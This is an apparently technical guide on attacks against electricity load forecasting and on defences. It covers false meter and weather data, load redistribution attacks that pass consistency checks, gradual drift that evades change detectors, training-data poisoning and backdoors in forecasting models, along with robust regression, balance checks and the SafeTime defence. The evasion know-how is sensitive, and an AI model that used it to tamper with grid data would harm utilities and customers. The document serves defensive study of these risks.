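| Road traffic | 0.0121 → 0.0127 | 0.0692 → 0.0655 |
| River flow | 10.62 → 7.35 | 12.06 → 10.10 |
| US births | 379.1 → 366.1 | 380.3 → 367.2 |

Adversarial training lowered the error under attack in every case, but only the traffic forecaster became more resistant, and only slightly. For river flow, the attack added 1.44 to the error before adversarial training and 2.75 afterwards. That model did better under attack only because it had become more accurate in general. For births, the attack added about as much error as before. A defender should therefore look at how much error the attack adds, as well as the total.

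Adversarial training also prepares a model mainly for the attacks used in training. Xu and Teng did find that the model trained with zeros coped well when the operator filled gaps with averages, even better than the model trained for that case. But Shi and colleagues warn that adversarial training can overfit to known attacks. After training, the defender should repeat the stress test with a different search and different limits, since a model that resists 20% changes to 32 meters may still be vulnerable to smaller changes to all 109.

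Shi and colleagues say that adversarial training can take a lot of computation for large pretrained models, and they assume a defender who can't alter the model at all. A utility that pays for forecasts from a closed model such as TimeGPT can't alter it either, but it can run a query-only stress test on its own load data before relying on the forecasts, and repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model.

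## What a distorted prediction does to operating decisions

A stress test shows how far false readings can move a forecast. The harm depends on whether anyone then makes a different decision.

Suppose a town has two generators of 100 MW each, and the second needs several hours' notice to start (the figures are invented). If the forecast is 98 MW and the load turns out to be 105 MW, the operator will have left the second generator off and the town will be 5 MW short. If the forecast is 110 MW and the load turns out to be 150 MW, the error is 40 MW instead of 7 MW, but both generators will be running and nobody will lose power.

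A forecast that is too high raises costs. If the load will be 95 MW and the forecast is 105 MW, the operator starts an unneeded generator. In many markets, the most expensive generator required sets the price for all of them. If the generator that should have set the price costs $20 per megawatt-hour and the unneeded one costs $60, this error could triple the day-ahead price.

### Generation schedules and reserves

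In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Tan and Zhang tested how false temperatures affect a day of grid operations. They forecast Swiss load a day ahead, used the forecast to choose which of seven simulated generators to start, and then tried to meet the actual load with those generators. The attacker altered temperature forecasts from an online weather service by up to 4°F (about 2°C), which raised the average load forecast error from under 2% to between 9% and 13%.

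When the attacker pushed the forecasts down, the operator had to cut off some customers on 19 or 22 of the 70 test days, depending on the attack method. On at least 60 days, the running generators couldn't change their output fast enough to follow the load. Chen, Tan and Zhang don't list matching counts for forecasts made without an attack alongside these, so some of the 60 days may be due to the small set of generators rather than the attack.

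The reserve was far too small to cover the error in the forecast. It was 3% of the forecast load, or 270 MW for a forecast of 9,000 MW, while the false temperatures could lower the forecast by more than 1,000 MW. The operator calculated the reserve from the false forecast, so the reserve also shrank as the forecast fell. Raising the forecasts mainly added cost. On some days the extra cost equalled that of four or five hours of normal operation.

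A real operator would probably cut off customers less often than the simulated one, which never revised its day-ahead plan. PJM's five-minute forecast, for example, would begin to reflect the higher load during the morning, and the operator could then start fast plants or import power. A second day-ahead forecast would help less if it used the same weather data. But the simulation also ignored power-line limits, which could make a shortage worse.

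If generation still falls short, the grid's frequency drops, and automatic generation control raises the output of power stations to restore it. In simulations in *Exploring the Effects of Load Altering Attacks on Load Frequency Control* (2025), this kind of control coped with a sudden load increase of up to 16%. The load itself rose in those simulations, not just its reported value, and the limit in an actual grid depends on how much spare output its generators have. An attacker might also tamper with the readings the control relies on. *A Taxonomy of Data Attacks in Power Systems* describes a case in which falsified measurements showed too much generation in one area. The control reduced output, which lowered the frequency and led to customers losing power.

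### False weather further upstream

Chen, Tan and Zhang's attacker altered a weather forecast on its way to the utility. In more recent work, the attacker alters the observations behind the forecast. Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, attacked GenCast, an AI weather model from Google. By changing less than 0.1% of the measurements, about what one satellite contributes, they could make the model predict heat waves that weren't coming or miss real storms. They also shifted the predicted path of Hurricane Katrina away from New Orleans. Even under ideal conditions, their detection tests caught less than 3.1% of the falsifications. Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Fails*, also steered AI weather forecasts towards chosen outcomes with small changes to the starting conditions.

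Imgrund and colleagues assumed white-box access, which is realistic because many weather models are public. But they changed GenCast's gridded input directly, whereas a real attacker would have to get false values past the weather agencies that combine and check the raw observations. They also didn't measure how much the altered weather forecasts would change a load forecast. Still, a utility can't treat a weather forecast as true just because it arrived over an authenticated connection, and two suppliers that use the same observations could both be wrong.

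### Restoring power after an outage

After a blackout, a grid has much less spare capacity to make up for a bad forecast. Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025) tested this on a modified 123-bus distribution feeder in *Cyber Resilience of Three-phase Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration under Sparse Adversarial Attack*, a revised version of the restoration study mentioned earlier. They split the feeder into four microgrids (sections that can run on their own generation) and reconnected the loads in up to four stages.

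The power came from inverters, which connect sources such as solar panels and batteries to the grid. Most had a fixed output, while one "grid-forming" inverter in each microgrid adjusted its output to balance the load. The attacker falsified the temperature, humidity and wind data used to forecast the loads at seven buses. Chao and colleagues then checked whether the resulting plans would work with the actual loads.

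| Microgrid | Fewest false weather values that made the plan fail | Stage that failed | Load left without power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None found | – | 0% |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 21.6% |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 1.2% |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 81.0% |

Plans for three of the four microgrids became infeasible, although the attacker changed no more than eight of the 288 weather values used in each forecast. The test covered only one simulated feeder, so the result doesn't estimate how often restoration would fail in practice.

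In microgrid 4, the grid-forming inverter absorbed a 21 kW error at stage 1, when it could supply anything up to its maximum output. From stage 2 onwards, the model also limited how much the inverter's output could change between stages. At stage 2, the inverter couldn't change its output enough to cover a 22 kW error in a load of 2,844 kW, so the plan became infeasible.

An error of 22 kW is only 0.8% of that load, and a forecast made from correct data could easily be that far off. ISO New England's strictest goal for forecast error is 1.8%, for a whole region. A small feeder is harder to predict, especially just after a blackout, when heaters and fridges restart together. Chao and colleagues assumed that the forecasts were accurate apart from the attack. A plan with so little margin would probably fail quite often without an attacker, so the study gives at least as much reason to worry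 about the plan as about the false data.

Measuring the load after stage 1 might have exposed the attack. An operator who found the load 21 kW above the forecast could have delayed stage 2 and revised the plan. Comparing the plan with one based on undistorted forecasts wouldn't have exposed the attack, because both reconnected the loads in the same order. Chao and colleagues also suggest planning for a range of possible loads and taking more power from the fixed-output inverters in the early stages, which leaves the grid-forming ones more spare capacity later.

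### False price forecasts

In industrial demand response, factories save money by shifting their electricity use to cheaper hours, which they need price forecasts to plan. In *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, published in July 2026, Kortmann and Cramer falsified the load, wind, solar and past-price data behind a forecast of German day-ahead prices. They had simulated factories plan production from the false forecast and pay the true prices.

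One study compared two attacks on a price forecast. The first made the forecast as wrong as possible. The second tried to invert the day's price pattern, so that expensive hours looked cheap. The first attack caused two to three times as much forecast error, but the second cost the factories more.

A factory that must run for two of the next three hours shows why. Suppose the true prices are €40, €60 and €80, so it should run in the first two hours and pay €100 for each megawatt it uses. If the attacker adds €50 to every forecast price, the average error is €50, but the first two hours still look cheapest and the factory loses nothing. If the attacker swaps the first and last prices, the average error is only €27, but the factory runs in the last two hours and pays €140. (These prices are invented.)

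The factories kept at least about 90% of their savings when the input changes stayed within the 10% cap (about a tenth of a standard deviation). The table shows the results of the upside-down attack on four kinds of electrolysis plant in November 2024.

| Product | Saving without an attack | Lost at the 10% cap | Lost with changes five times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | €81,000 | €2,900 | €60,400 |
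| Chlorine | €9,000 | €600 | €8,000 |
| Aluminium | €305,000 | €16,800 | €401,500 |
| Hydrogen | €896,000 | €40,900 | €785,500 |

With the larger changes, the aluminium plant would have done better to ignore prices and run steadily. The attacker knew the forecasting model but used only a simple rule to choose the false price pattern. Kortmann and Cramer expect that an attack designed around a factory's own schedule could do more damage, so 90% isn't a guaranteed minimum.

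### The right total in the wrong places

A load redistribution attack can lead the operator to make a harmful decision even when the total load is exactly right. This example uses the three-bus grid again, with new invented figures. The load is 60 MW at bus 2 and 90 MW at bus 3. Bus 1 has a cheap generator and bus 3 has an expensive one. Line 1–3 can carry at most 78 MW. It would carry 80 MW if the cheap generator supplied all the load, so the operator runs the expensive one at 3 MW to bring the flow down to the limit.

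The attacker now makes 12 MW of load appear to move from bus 3 to bus 2, and alters the flow readings to match.

| | True value (MW) | Value the operator sees (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Load at bus 2 | 60 | 72 |
| Load at bus 3 | 90 | 78 |
| Total load | 150 | 150 |
| Flow on line 1–3, expensive generator on | 78 | 74 |
| Flow on line 1–3, expensive generator off | 80 | 76 |

Because the line seems to have 4 MW to spare, the dispatch software turns off the expensive generator. The line is then overloaded at 80 MW, while the operator sees a safe 76 MW. The readings are consistent with one another, so the residual test detects no error.

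Elnour and colleagues use load shift to measure how detectable such an attack is. Load shift is the largest change at any one point, as a percentage of the true load there. In this example it is 20%, because 12 MW is a fifth of the load at bus 2. In Liang and colleagues' simulations of an uncongested grid, attacks with load shifts of up to 20% had almost no effect. Here, the line was already at its flow limit, so a small change in the apparent flow changed the dispatch.

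Large grids usually keep more spare capacity on their lines. In *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested load redistribution attacks on a synthetic 2,000-bus model of the Texas grid. The N-1 rule requires the grid to stay within its limits even after losing any one line or generator, so the busiest line carried only 77% of its normal limit at peak load. Attacks designed for simpler dispatch software, like that in the three-bus example, caused no overloads.

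Chu and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the dispatch software. The attacker could overload 8 of 25 targeted lines and transformers, but only if another particular line or transformer also failed. In one case the operator saw no problem, but the loss of one particular line would have pushed the target to 112% of its limit. Most of the overloads were below 10%, which would give the operator some time before the equipment overheated and disconnected. One of the attacks required control of the measurements at more than 800 buses. An operator who follows the N-1 rule is therefore much safer than the three-bus example suggests, though a successful attack would remove some of that protection without the operator knowing.

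False load readings can also make a healthy line look overloaded. Verma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Solar Integration on Grid Security*, simulated this on a 118-bus grid. To relieve the apparent overloads, the dispatch software used costlier generators and cut off 76 MW of load, which added $8,700 to an hourly cost of about $135,000. When the attacker also falsified readings from solar plants at their peak output, the extra cost rose to $24,100 an hour and the load cut off to 126 MW. A control centre can call a large power station to check its output, but it often has no direct link to small solar plants. However, the simulation allowed changes of up to 50% at each load, and a check on individual loads might well catch changes that large.

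### How much error a decision can absorb

To set a tolerance, the defender starts with the outcome to avoid and works back to the smallest prediction error that could cause it. For a power shortage, this is

$$e_{\max} = C - \hat{L} - G - q$$

where $C$ is the generating capacity that will be available, $\hat{L}$ the forecast load, $G$ the largest generator that might fail, and $q$ an allowance for ordinary forecast error. With invented values of 1,120, 1,000, 70 and 30 MW, the forecast can be a further 20 MW too low before customers are at risk. If a stress test shows that an attacker could lower the forecast by 35 MW, the plan isn't safe. The operator could schedule more capacity, protect more readings or prepare a fallback forecast. A 40 MW plant that can start quickly would also raise the tolerance to 60 MW, but only if the operator notices the error in time from readings the attacker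 can't alter.

An operator will usually tolerate a larger error when a forecast is too high than when it is too low. The size of error they will accept in a high forecast depends on how much they are willing to spend on unneeded generation.

The factory in the three-hour example will still choose the right hours as long as every forecast price is wrong by less than €10, which is half the €20 gap between the second and third prices. An error of any size does no harm if it is the same in all three prices, so a limit on the average error would be the wrong test.

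The defender can base a lower limit for line 1–3 on the largest load shift that would escape notice. If that shift is 20%, the attacker can hide 4 MW of flow, so lowering the limit in the dispatch software from 78 MW to 74 MW keeps the true flow within 78 MW even during the attack. Chu and colleagues suggest lowering line limits in this way. But the expensive generator would then have to run at 9 MW instead of 3 MW whenever the loads are this high, even when no one is attacking.

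Simple formulas like these don't work for a full generation schedule, where a small error can switch a whole power station on or off. The defender can instead run the scheduling software on forecasts with increasingly large errors, then test each plan against the actual load, much as Chao and colleagues did. The errors should change the daily pattern as well as the total, since a forecast that misses a steep morning rise can cause trouble even if its daily average is right.

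A tolerance calculated for one season may not hold in another. In summer, solar power gave German prices such a strong daily pattern that Kortmann and Cramer's attack could not easily reverse it, and demand response still saved money under the largest changes they tested. In winter, changes of the same size eliminated nearly all the savings.

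## Checking readings before they reach the predictor

Once a utility knows how much error its decisions can tolerate, it can check incoming readings to try to keep undetected falsification below that limit. Much of this checking happens at the head-end. In the system that Lekidis and colleagues describe, the head-end validates readings as it collects them. Someone who controls the head-end could switch off the checks, so the utility should run at least the balance check, the most demanding one, on a separate computer.

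### Is the message genuine and recent?

A valid end-to-end authentication tag shows that a message wasn't changed on the way to the head-end, but it doesn't show that the message is new. An attacker could record a genuine reading on a mild evening and resend it on a cold one. To prevent this, the tag has to cover a time stamp or a counter that rises with every message, and the head-end has to reject any message whose counter is no higher than the last one it accepted.

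The head-end should also record when each reading arrived, so that someone can later work out which forecasts ran without it.

DLMS/COSEM, a widely used standard for exchanging data with meters, can encrypt messages, add authentication tags using AES (a standard cipher with a shared secret key) and number messages to prevent replay. It protects the message itself, so it can work end to end. But a meter can follow the standard and still send unprotected readings, so a defender has to find out which settings are in use.

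IEC 62351 is a set of security standards for the protocols that control centres use to communicate with substations and with one another. It relies largely on TLS, which also protects websites. IEC 62351 could protect a feeder meter's reading on its way through SCADA, but it doesn't cover a household meter's DLMS/COSEM messages. TLS protects each connection separately, so like other link-by-link protection, it leaves readings exposed at gateways.

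Neither standard can show that the meter measured correctly, because the meter computes the tag after it produces the reading. Badr, Ibrahem and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of False-Reading Attacks in the AMI Net-Metering System*, warn that someone can install malicious firmware through a meter's local service port, which usually has only a weak password. Even an untouched meter will send a correctly tagged but misleading reading if someone has wired part of the house around it.

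### Is the value possible?

A range limit rejects values that a customer's connection can't produce. A house with a 100-amp, 230-volt supply can draw about 23 kW, so a reading of 40 kWh for one hour must be wrong. A rate limit rejects readings that differ too much from the previous one. It has to be loose for a single house, because plugging in an electric car can add 7 kW at once. It can be much tighter for a feeder, because its customers rarely all switch things on together.

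These limits catch faults and clumsy attacks. Badr and colleagues criticise earlier studies for simulating attackers who reported solar power after sunset, or more power than the panels could generate. Simple rules would catch both without machine learning, so a good detection rate against such attacks is weak evidence that a detector works well.

A more careful attacker can keep false readings within the range limit and still change the total substantially. In the hypothetical feeder with 109 meters of 10 kW each, a limit of 23 kW would let an attacker who controls 32 meters raise the total by 416 kW, or 38%. Raising a meter's reading by 20%, from 10 to 12 kW, would leave it well below the limit.

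### Does it fit the customer's own history?

The utility can forecast each customer's next reading from earlier ones and flag readings that differ greatly from the forecast. Wei and colleagues review a version that uses ARIMA, a statistical method suited to data whose average drifts over time. Adding checks on the mean and variance of the readings reportedly reduced electricity theft by about 78%. Wei and colleagues caution that researchers had tested detectors of this kind only on given examples of attacks, without modelling how a thief might respond.

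An attacker can evade a check for sudden changes by altering the readings gradually. Suppose the utility compares each week with the one before and flags changes above 15%. An attacker who raises the readings by 2% a week will have them 22% too high after ten weeks without setting off the check. Comparing with the same season last year would expose this, but it would also flag customers who have bought a heat pump since then.

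Badr and colleagues point out that if a customer reports false readings from the first day, a detector trained on that customer's data will learn them as normal. They prefer one detector trained on many customers' data, which can also check new customers who have no past readings to compare with.

### Does it fit the neighbours and the weather?

Another method in Wei and colleagues' review compares customers with one another. It reduces each customer's usage pattern to two numbers that capture most of the variation, then flags customers who fall outside the clusters. They argue that an attacker would need complete knowledge of every meter to work out how to avoid detection, which seems too optimistic. Raising all of an ordinary household's readings by 20% doesn't change the shape of its daily usage, so the household may well stay in its cluster. An attacker at a concentrator could also raise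 a whole street's readings together, so it is better to compare a house with similar houses that report through other concentrators.

Weather data have the advantage of not coming from the meters. Badr and colleagues tested how much they help detect false readings from homes that have solar panels and a single net meter, which reports consumption minus generation. They used hourly data from 31 customers of the Australian distributor Ausgrid over 1,096 days. They made four false days from each honest one by simulating four attacks. The customer cheated for only part of the day in one attack and all day in the others. They trained a neural network to tell honest days from false ones, giving it more information at each stage.

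| Data the detector used | False days detected | Honest days flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Meter readings only | 95.74% | 3.79% |
| Plus sunlight and temperature | 97.06% | 3.35% |
| Plus panel capacity, day and season | 98.59% | 2.92% |

The extra information cut the share of false days that the detector missed from 4.26% to 1.41%. Some of that improvement may come from how the researchers built the attacks. Three of the four formulas for the false readings used the panel capacity, so a detector given the capacity could partly have learned to recognise the formulas. Even the best version would flag about three honest customers a day on a feeder with 109 such homes.

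All four attacks also aimed to lower the customer's bill. The study didn't test attacks that push the readings the other way to raise the load forecast. A householder can't change the recorded sunshine, but an attacker with access to the utility's weather feed might be able to. The method should work less well for homes without panels, since their readings depend less directly on the weather.

### Do the totals balance?

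The power entering a feeder has to equal the power its customers use plus the losses in lines and transformers. If $m_i$ are the customers' readings, $L$ the estimated losses and $F$ the reading at the start of the feeder, the discrepancy is

$$d = \sum_i m_i + L - F$$

With unfalsified readings and a good loss estimate, $d$ is close to zero. The table applies this check to the invented feeder, assuming losses of 40 kW.

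| Situation | Customers' total (kW) | Feeder reading (kW) | Discrepancy (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest readings | 1,090 | 1,130 | 0 |
| 32 meters report 20% too much | 1,154 | 1,130 | 64 |
| 16 report 20% too much, 16 report 20% too little | 1,090 | 1,130 | 0 |
| 32 report 20% too much and the feeder reading is false too | 1,154 | 1,194 | 0 |

If the utility knows its losses to within 1% of the load, or about 11 kW, a discrepancy of 64 kW is easy to detect. If it knows them only to within 6%, the same attack could pass as ordinary uncertainty. An attacker who knows the 11 kW margin can stay within it by raising the readings of five meters by 20%, which adds 10 kW. The check therefore limits hidden errors in the total to about 1% instead of 5.9%. That would be enough for many decisions, though in Chao and colleagues' restoration test an error of 0.8% made a plan fail.

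To keep the margin at 1%, the utility has to adjust its estimate of line losses as the load changes. Losses grow with the square of the current, so a 40 kW loss falls to about 10 kW when the load halves. A utility that kept assuming 40 kW would be wrong by about 30 kW, or 5.5% of the lower load. The meters' clocks also have to agree. If the load is rising by 220 kW an hour and the feeder meter's hour begins three minutes late, that alone creates an 11 kW discrepancy. Missing readings add more uncertainty, because the utility has to estimate them. If the meters deliver their data once a day, the check comes too late for that day's forecasts.

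Theft and unmetered loads such as street lights make the feeder reading higher than the customers' total plus losses. Few innocent causes make it lower, so a utility should take seriously any case where customers appear to use more than the feeder supplied. An attacker who lowers customers' readings is harder to notice, especially where theft is common. Wei and colleagues cite a World Bank report that puts theft as high as 50% in parts of some developing countries. If the usual gap is steady, the utility can watch for changes in it instead.

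The third row of the table is a load redistribution attack. A forecaster that adds up the readings would be unaffected, but one that gives the raised readings a weight of 1.2 and the lowered ones a weight of 0.8 would forecast about 13 kW too much. As in the three-bus example, the operator could also misjudge the flows on the lines. Meters at each street transformer would reveal load that appears to move from one transformer to another, but not between two houses on the same transformer. A move between those houses can't change the flow on any line above the transformer.

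In the last row, the feeder meter shares the customers' compromised concentrator, so the attacker adds 64 kW to the feeder reading and the check becomes useless. The utility should collect the feeder reading by a separate route, such as SCADA, and make sure the two routes don't share a password or a server. A false feeder reading alone can also make honest customers appear to be reporting too much.

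### Finding the tampered meters

A discrepancy doesn't show which readings are false. Wei and colleagues list this as a drawback of balance meters, along with the cost of installing them. One method in their review first compares each neighbourhood's total with the reading at its transformer, then looks for abnormal patterns among the customers where power seems to be missing. The accuracy of the second step is limited by the history check it relies on.

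*Inference of Tampered Smart Meters with Validations from Feeder-Level Power Injections* (Tang, Ten and Schneider, 2019) proposes using the grid's switches to narrow the search for tampered meters. The operator moves a section of one feeder to its neighbour and sees whether the discrepancy moves with it. In the paper's example, two feeders supply six loads between them, and there is an alarm on the second feeder. The operator first connects the feeders so that nobody loses power, then isolates a load that has its own generator. If both feeders now balance, the false readings come from the isolated load; if the first feeder now shows the discrepancy, they come from the load it has taken over. The operator then checks individual customers' meters, starting with those that have produced the most abnormal readings.

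The idea is sound, but the evidence for it is thin. Tang and colleagues demonstrate the method on a small virtual network and report no detection rates. Because switching is complex and costly, they start it only when the discrepancy exceeds 20% of normal consumption, so the 5.9% discrepancy in the invented feeder would not trigger it. They also assume that SCADA is secure, and the method works only if the attacker keeps falsifying the same readings while the operator moves the switches. For smaller discrepancies, temporary meters at a few transformers might be a more practical way to find the source.

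### Keeping the cryptography up to date

Authentication works only as long as nobody can forge the tags or obtain the keys. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency and two other US offices said jointly that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but that these posed no immediate and widespread threat. Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) added that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and don't affect the US post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Neither statement identifies the affected algorithms, so there is no public basis for saying whether smart meters are affected.

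Much of the speculation concerns P-256, an elliptic curve used for digital signatures and for agreeing on secret keys. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that P-256 was broken, though perhaps in a narrower sense than most people would assume. This is unconfirmed. If true, it would matter for some meters, because one of the three DLMS/COSEM security suites uses P-256 alongside AES. The other two use AES alone or with the larger curve P-384. Even with the P-256 suite, meters can protect routine readings with AES tags. The danger would be in forged signatures and in any AES keys that the devices had agreed on using P-256.

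The NSA has also published guidance for the most sensitive government networks. *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) quotes its instruction to record which algorithms each system uses and to look for elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) points out that the NSA doesn't say in the guidance that the listed algorithms have been broken. The guidance isn't aimed at electricity meters, but a utility would benefit from making the same record for every meter model. The record should include the signatures that protect firmware updates, because anyone who could forge those could install software that reports false values and tags them correctly with the meter's own key.

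Meters stay in service for a long time, so changing their cryptography is slow. According to Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*, the US standards agency NIST decided in October to deprecate RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography after 2030. Soghoian reports that NIST has since promised a faster timetable. A meter installed at the end of 2026 will still be sending readings in 2041 if it lasts 15 years (an assumed figure).

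A software update may not be enough to change the algorithms. Utilities buy meters by the million at low cost, and Wei and colleagues note that this can limit the hardware inside. A P-256 signature takes 64 bytes, while the smallest in NIST's main post-quantum signature standard takes 2,420, which is a lot for a small memory or a slow radio link. Matishak and Martin quote the NSA's warning that buying equipment without quantum-resistant protection could "require costly hardware replacement". A utility ordering meters now should ask whether they have enough memory and processing power for the new algorithms, and whether it can change both algorithms and keys remotely.

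An attacker who records encrypted readings today and decrypts them in ten years will learn what they contain but can't change a forecast that has already been used. The attacker could still use those years of genuine readings to design plausible false ones. To falsify a reading, the attacker must forge messages while the head-end still accepts the old algorithm, so the utility has to turn that algorithm off as well as add the new one.

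Soghoian warns that a rushed migration can take important systems down. A faulty update sent to every meter at once could remove all their readings from the forecast, so it makes sense to try each update on a small group first. Feeder meters are a good place to start because there are far fewer of them and each provides a check on the total from many customers.

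## Keeping falsified history out of model training

A false reading that gets past the intake checks stays in the archive, so the next time the utility retrains its forecaster, the model learns from it as if it were true.

### How a brief compromise becomes a lasting error

A hypothetical utility forecasts July load from the average of the last two Julys. An attacker inflates the recorded load by 20% for two weeks in July and then loses access. Forecasts for the next two Julys will be about 4.5% too high, because 14 of the 62 July days in the training data for each are false. Forecasts for other months are unaffected, so checking the model's accuracy in autumn would not reveal the problem.

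Training on a longer history makes the error smaller, but it lasts longer. With the seven years of history PJM used in its tests, the same fortnight of falsified data would raise July forecasts by about 1.3% for seven years.

One false reading can also appear in many training examples. If a forecaster predicts the next hour from the last 24 hourly readings, its training windows overlap, so each reading appears in 25 examples, 24 times as an input and once as the correct answer.

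If an attacker corrupts much of the historical data, the model's forecasts shift overall, and the utility has some chance of noticing. A backdoor is harder to spot. The attacker plants examples that train the model to respond to a particular input pattern, called the trigger. The model forecasts more or less normally until the trigger appears, then produces a forecast the attacker chose.

### How much false data robust regression can withstand

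Robust regression limits the influence of data points that fit the model badly. In another invented example, a town's electric heating uses 5 MW for each degree below 16°C. The utility has records for ten winter days, two each at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 degrees below 16°C. It fits the model $y = bx$, where $y$ is the heating load and $x$ is the number of degrees below 16°C.

Ordinary least squares picks the slope $b$ that minimises $\sum (y - bx)^2$. L1 regression minimises $\sum |y - bx|$, so a large error counts in proportion to its size instead of its square. The table shows each method's forecast for a day 10 degrees below, when the true load is 50 MW.

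| Days with load inflated by 50% | Least squares (MW) | L1 regression (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 |
| Six mildest | 56 | 50 |
| Three coldest | 65 | 50 |
| Four coldest | 69 | 75 |

With three false days, the true slope of 5 gives a total error of 70 MW against the recorded loads, while the false slope of 7.5 gives 80 MW. L1 regression therefore keeps the true slope. With a fourth false day, the total error is 90 MW for the true slope and 60 MW for the false one, so L1 regression switches to the false slope and does worse than least squares.

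L1 regression withstands false data on six days out of ten if those days are mild, but fails with four if they are cold, because cold days have more influence on the slope. The overall share of false data can therefore be misleading. An attacker who falsifies readings during one cold spell could do more harm than one who falsifies more readings in spring.

Huber's method is a compromise between the two. In *Ensuring Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting with A Robust Statistical Method*, Jiao, Tang and colleagues describe how the software fits the model, gives less weight to loads with large residuals, and refits until the result settles. They changed the method to reduce the weight of a fixed percentage of the loads, which worked better when a large share of the loads was false or the false loads had been altered by large amounts. But the utility has to choose that percentage without knowing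 how much of its history is false.

### What the load-forecasting benchmarks found

An early benchmark, *Benchmarking robustness of load forecasting models under data integrity attacks* (Hong, 2017), compared linear regression, support vector regression, a neural network and fuzzy regression. In its tests, support vector regression held up best, closely followed by linear regression, but all four failed when the attacks were large. In a follow-up, *Robust regression models for load forecasting* (Hong, 2018), L1 regression was the best of three robust methods.

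In *A robust support vector regression model for electric load forecasting*, Luo, Hong and colleagues (2022) then tested five models on data from a 2012 forecasting competition. They falsified randomly chosen hours in two years of hourly loads, trained the models on those two years, and tested them on the next year. Their own model, a weighted form of support vector regression, first runs an L1 regression and then gives little weight to loads far from that regression's fit. The table shows the average percentage error when the falsified loads were 50% too high on average.

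| Share falsified | Least squares | Reweighted least squares | L1 | Support vector | Weighted support vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| 40% | 17.4 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 6.9 | 5.3 |
| 50% | 22.7 | 10.4 | 6.0 | 8.9 | 5.6 |
| 60% | 27.4 | 21.9 | 10.4 | 12.9 | 5.8 |
| 70% | 32.5 | 29.2 | 20.6 | 19.8 | 9.6 |
| 80% | 37.2 | 35.3 | 31.2 | 28.7 | 19.3 |

If a forecast becomes unusable at 10% error, least squares fails by the time 40% of the loads are false, L1 regression at about 60%, and the weighted model between 70% and 80%. Many operators would set a lower limit, since 10% is nearly double the error on unfalsified data. Least squares can also fail with far less false data. When 5% of the loads were roughly tripled, its error reached almost 10%, while L1 regression's error stayed at 5.3%.

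The weighted model's result at 70% depends on how erratic the false data are. The size of the changes varied so much that about one in six of the supposedly inflated loads was too low. When Luo and colleagues halved that variation, the weighted model's error at 70% rose from 9.6% to 28.3%. An attacker who inflates every chosen load by a similar amount is therefore much harder to resist.

Small changes to every load are even harder to handle, because no unaltered majority remains. With an average increase of 10%, the error was 8.9% for least squares and 8.3% for the weighted model, so the weighting hardly helped. With an average increase of 2.5%, the least-squares error fell slightly, from 5.2% to 5.1%, presumably because the forecast from unaltered data had been a little low for the test year. Luo and colleagues left testing a slowly growing bias to future work.

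A newer method makes the largest outliers count least. Song and Wang (2025), in *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection*, fit a correction $z_i$ for each past load along with the regression. If the residual $r_i$ is within a threshold $\tau$, the correction is zero. Otherwise it is

$$z_i = r_i - \frac{\tau^2}{r_i}$$

With a threshold of 10 MW, a load 50 MW above the fit gets a correction of 48 MW, which leaves only 2 MW to influence the regression. A load 20 MW above the fit gets a correction of 15 MW, which leaves 5 MW. A false load within the threshold gets no correction, so this method doesn't correct small changes either.

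Song and Wang tested a two-stage version on New England loads, falsifying up to 80% of the history, and report that it made forecasts substantially more robust. On unfalsified data, its average error was 4.1%, practically the same as that of ordinary regression. They also found that robust methods generally fail at a smaller share of false data as the number of input variables grows. Their load model has 285 input variables, so the first stage fits a smaller set of combined variables to give the second stage a more robust starting point.

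### Backdoors

In *Mind the Intention*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) showed in simulations that a backdoored forecaster can disrupt a distribution network's operation. Robust regression isn't designed for backdoors, because the planted training examples can be a small share of the data and needn't change ordinary forecasts much.

Most defences built for other kinds of model don't work well either. In *TimeGuard*, Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026) adapted 13 of them to forecasting. Methods that filter out whole training samples did little, because the attacker had altered only some channels (data series, such as individual meters) and the unaltered ones masked the signs of tampering. Methods that look for unusual training errors also failed, because the models learned the falsified samples about as easily as the genuine ones. Further training on a small trusted dataset helped somewhat.

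Nguyen and colleagues' own method trains on the channels and times it rates as reliable, and needs no trusted data. Obioma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Betrays the Trigger*, take a different approach, called SafeTime. An attacker can disguise the trigger, but the false values that follow it have to push the forecast in a consistent way, or the model won't learn the response. SafeTime works in four steps:

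1. It looks for movements that recur more strongly than the same channels' behaviour at that time of day on other days.
2. It checks whether the unsuspected channels can explain each suspicious one.
3. It replaces the values the model should learn to predict in the flagged channels with estimates from the unflagged ones.
4. The utility trains its usual model on the result.

Obioma and colleagues tested SafeTime on five datasets covering traffic, weather and electricity. They counted an attack as successful when the forecast was closer to the attacker's target than to the true values. Forecasts sometimes meet this criterion by chance, without a trigger.

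| Attack and data | No trigger | No defence | TimeGuard | SafeTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BackTime, electricity | 2.8% | 85.4% | 17.8% | 2.3% |
| BackTime, all five datasets | 15.1% | 79.5% | 31.1% | 13.8% |
| TDBA, all five datasets | 35.5% | 54.0% | 55.1% | 32.0% |

SafeTime still flagged 351 of the 352 attacked channels when an adaptive attacker knew the algorithm, its settings and the data. It missed one channel in the electricity data, where the backdoor survived almost intact after the attacker gave up on the other 95. That could be serious if the missed channel were the total for a whole region.

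SafeTime assumes that the attacker has altered only a minority of channels and that the other channels can predict the altered ones. Someone who controls the head-end could break the first assumption by altering most channels. If a forecaster is trained on a single regional load series, there are no other load channels to predict that series from.

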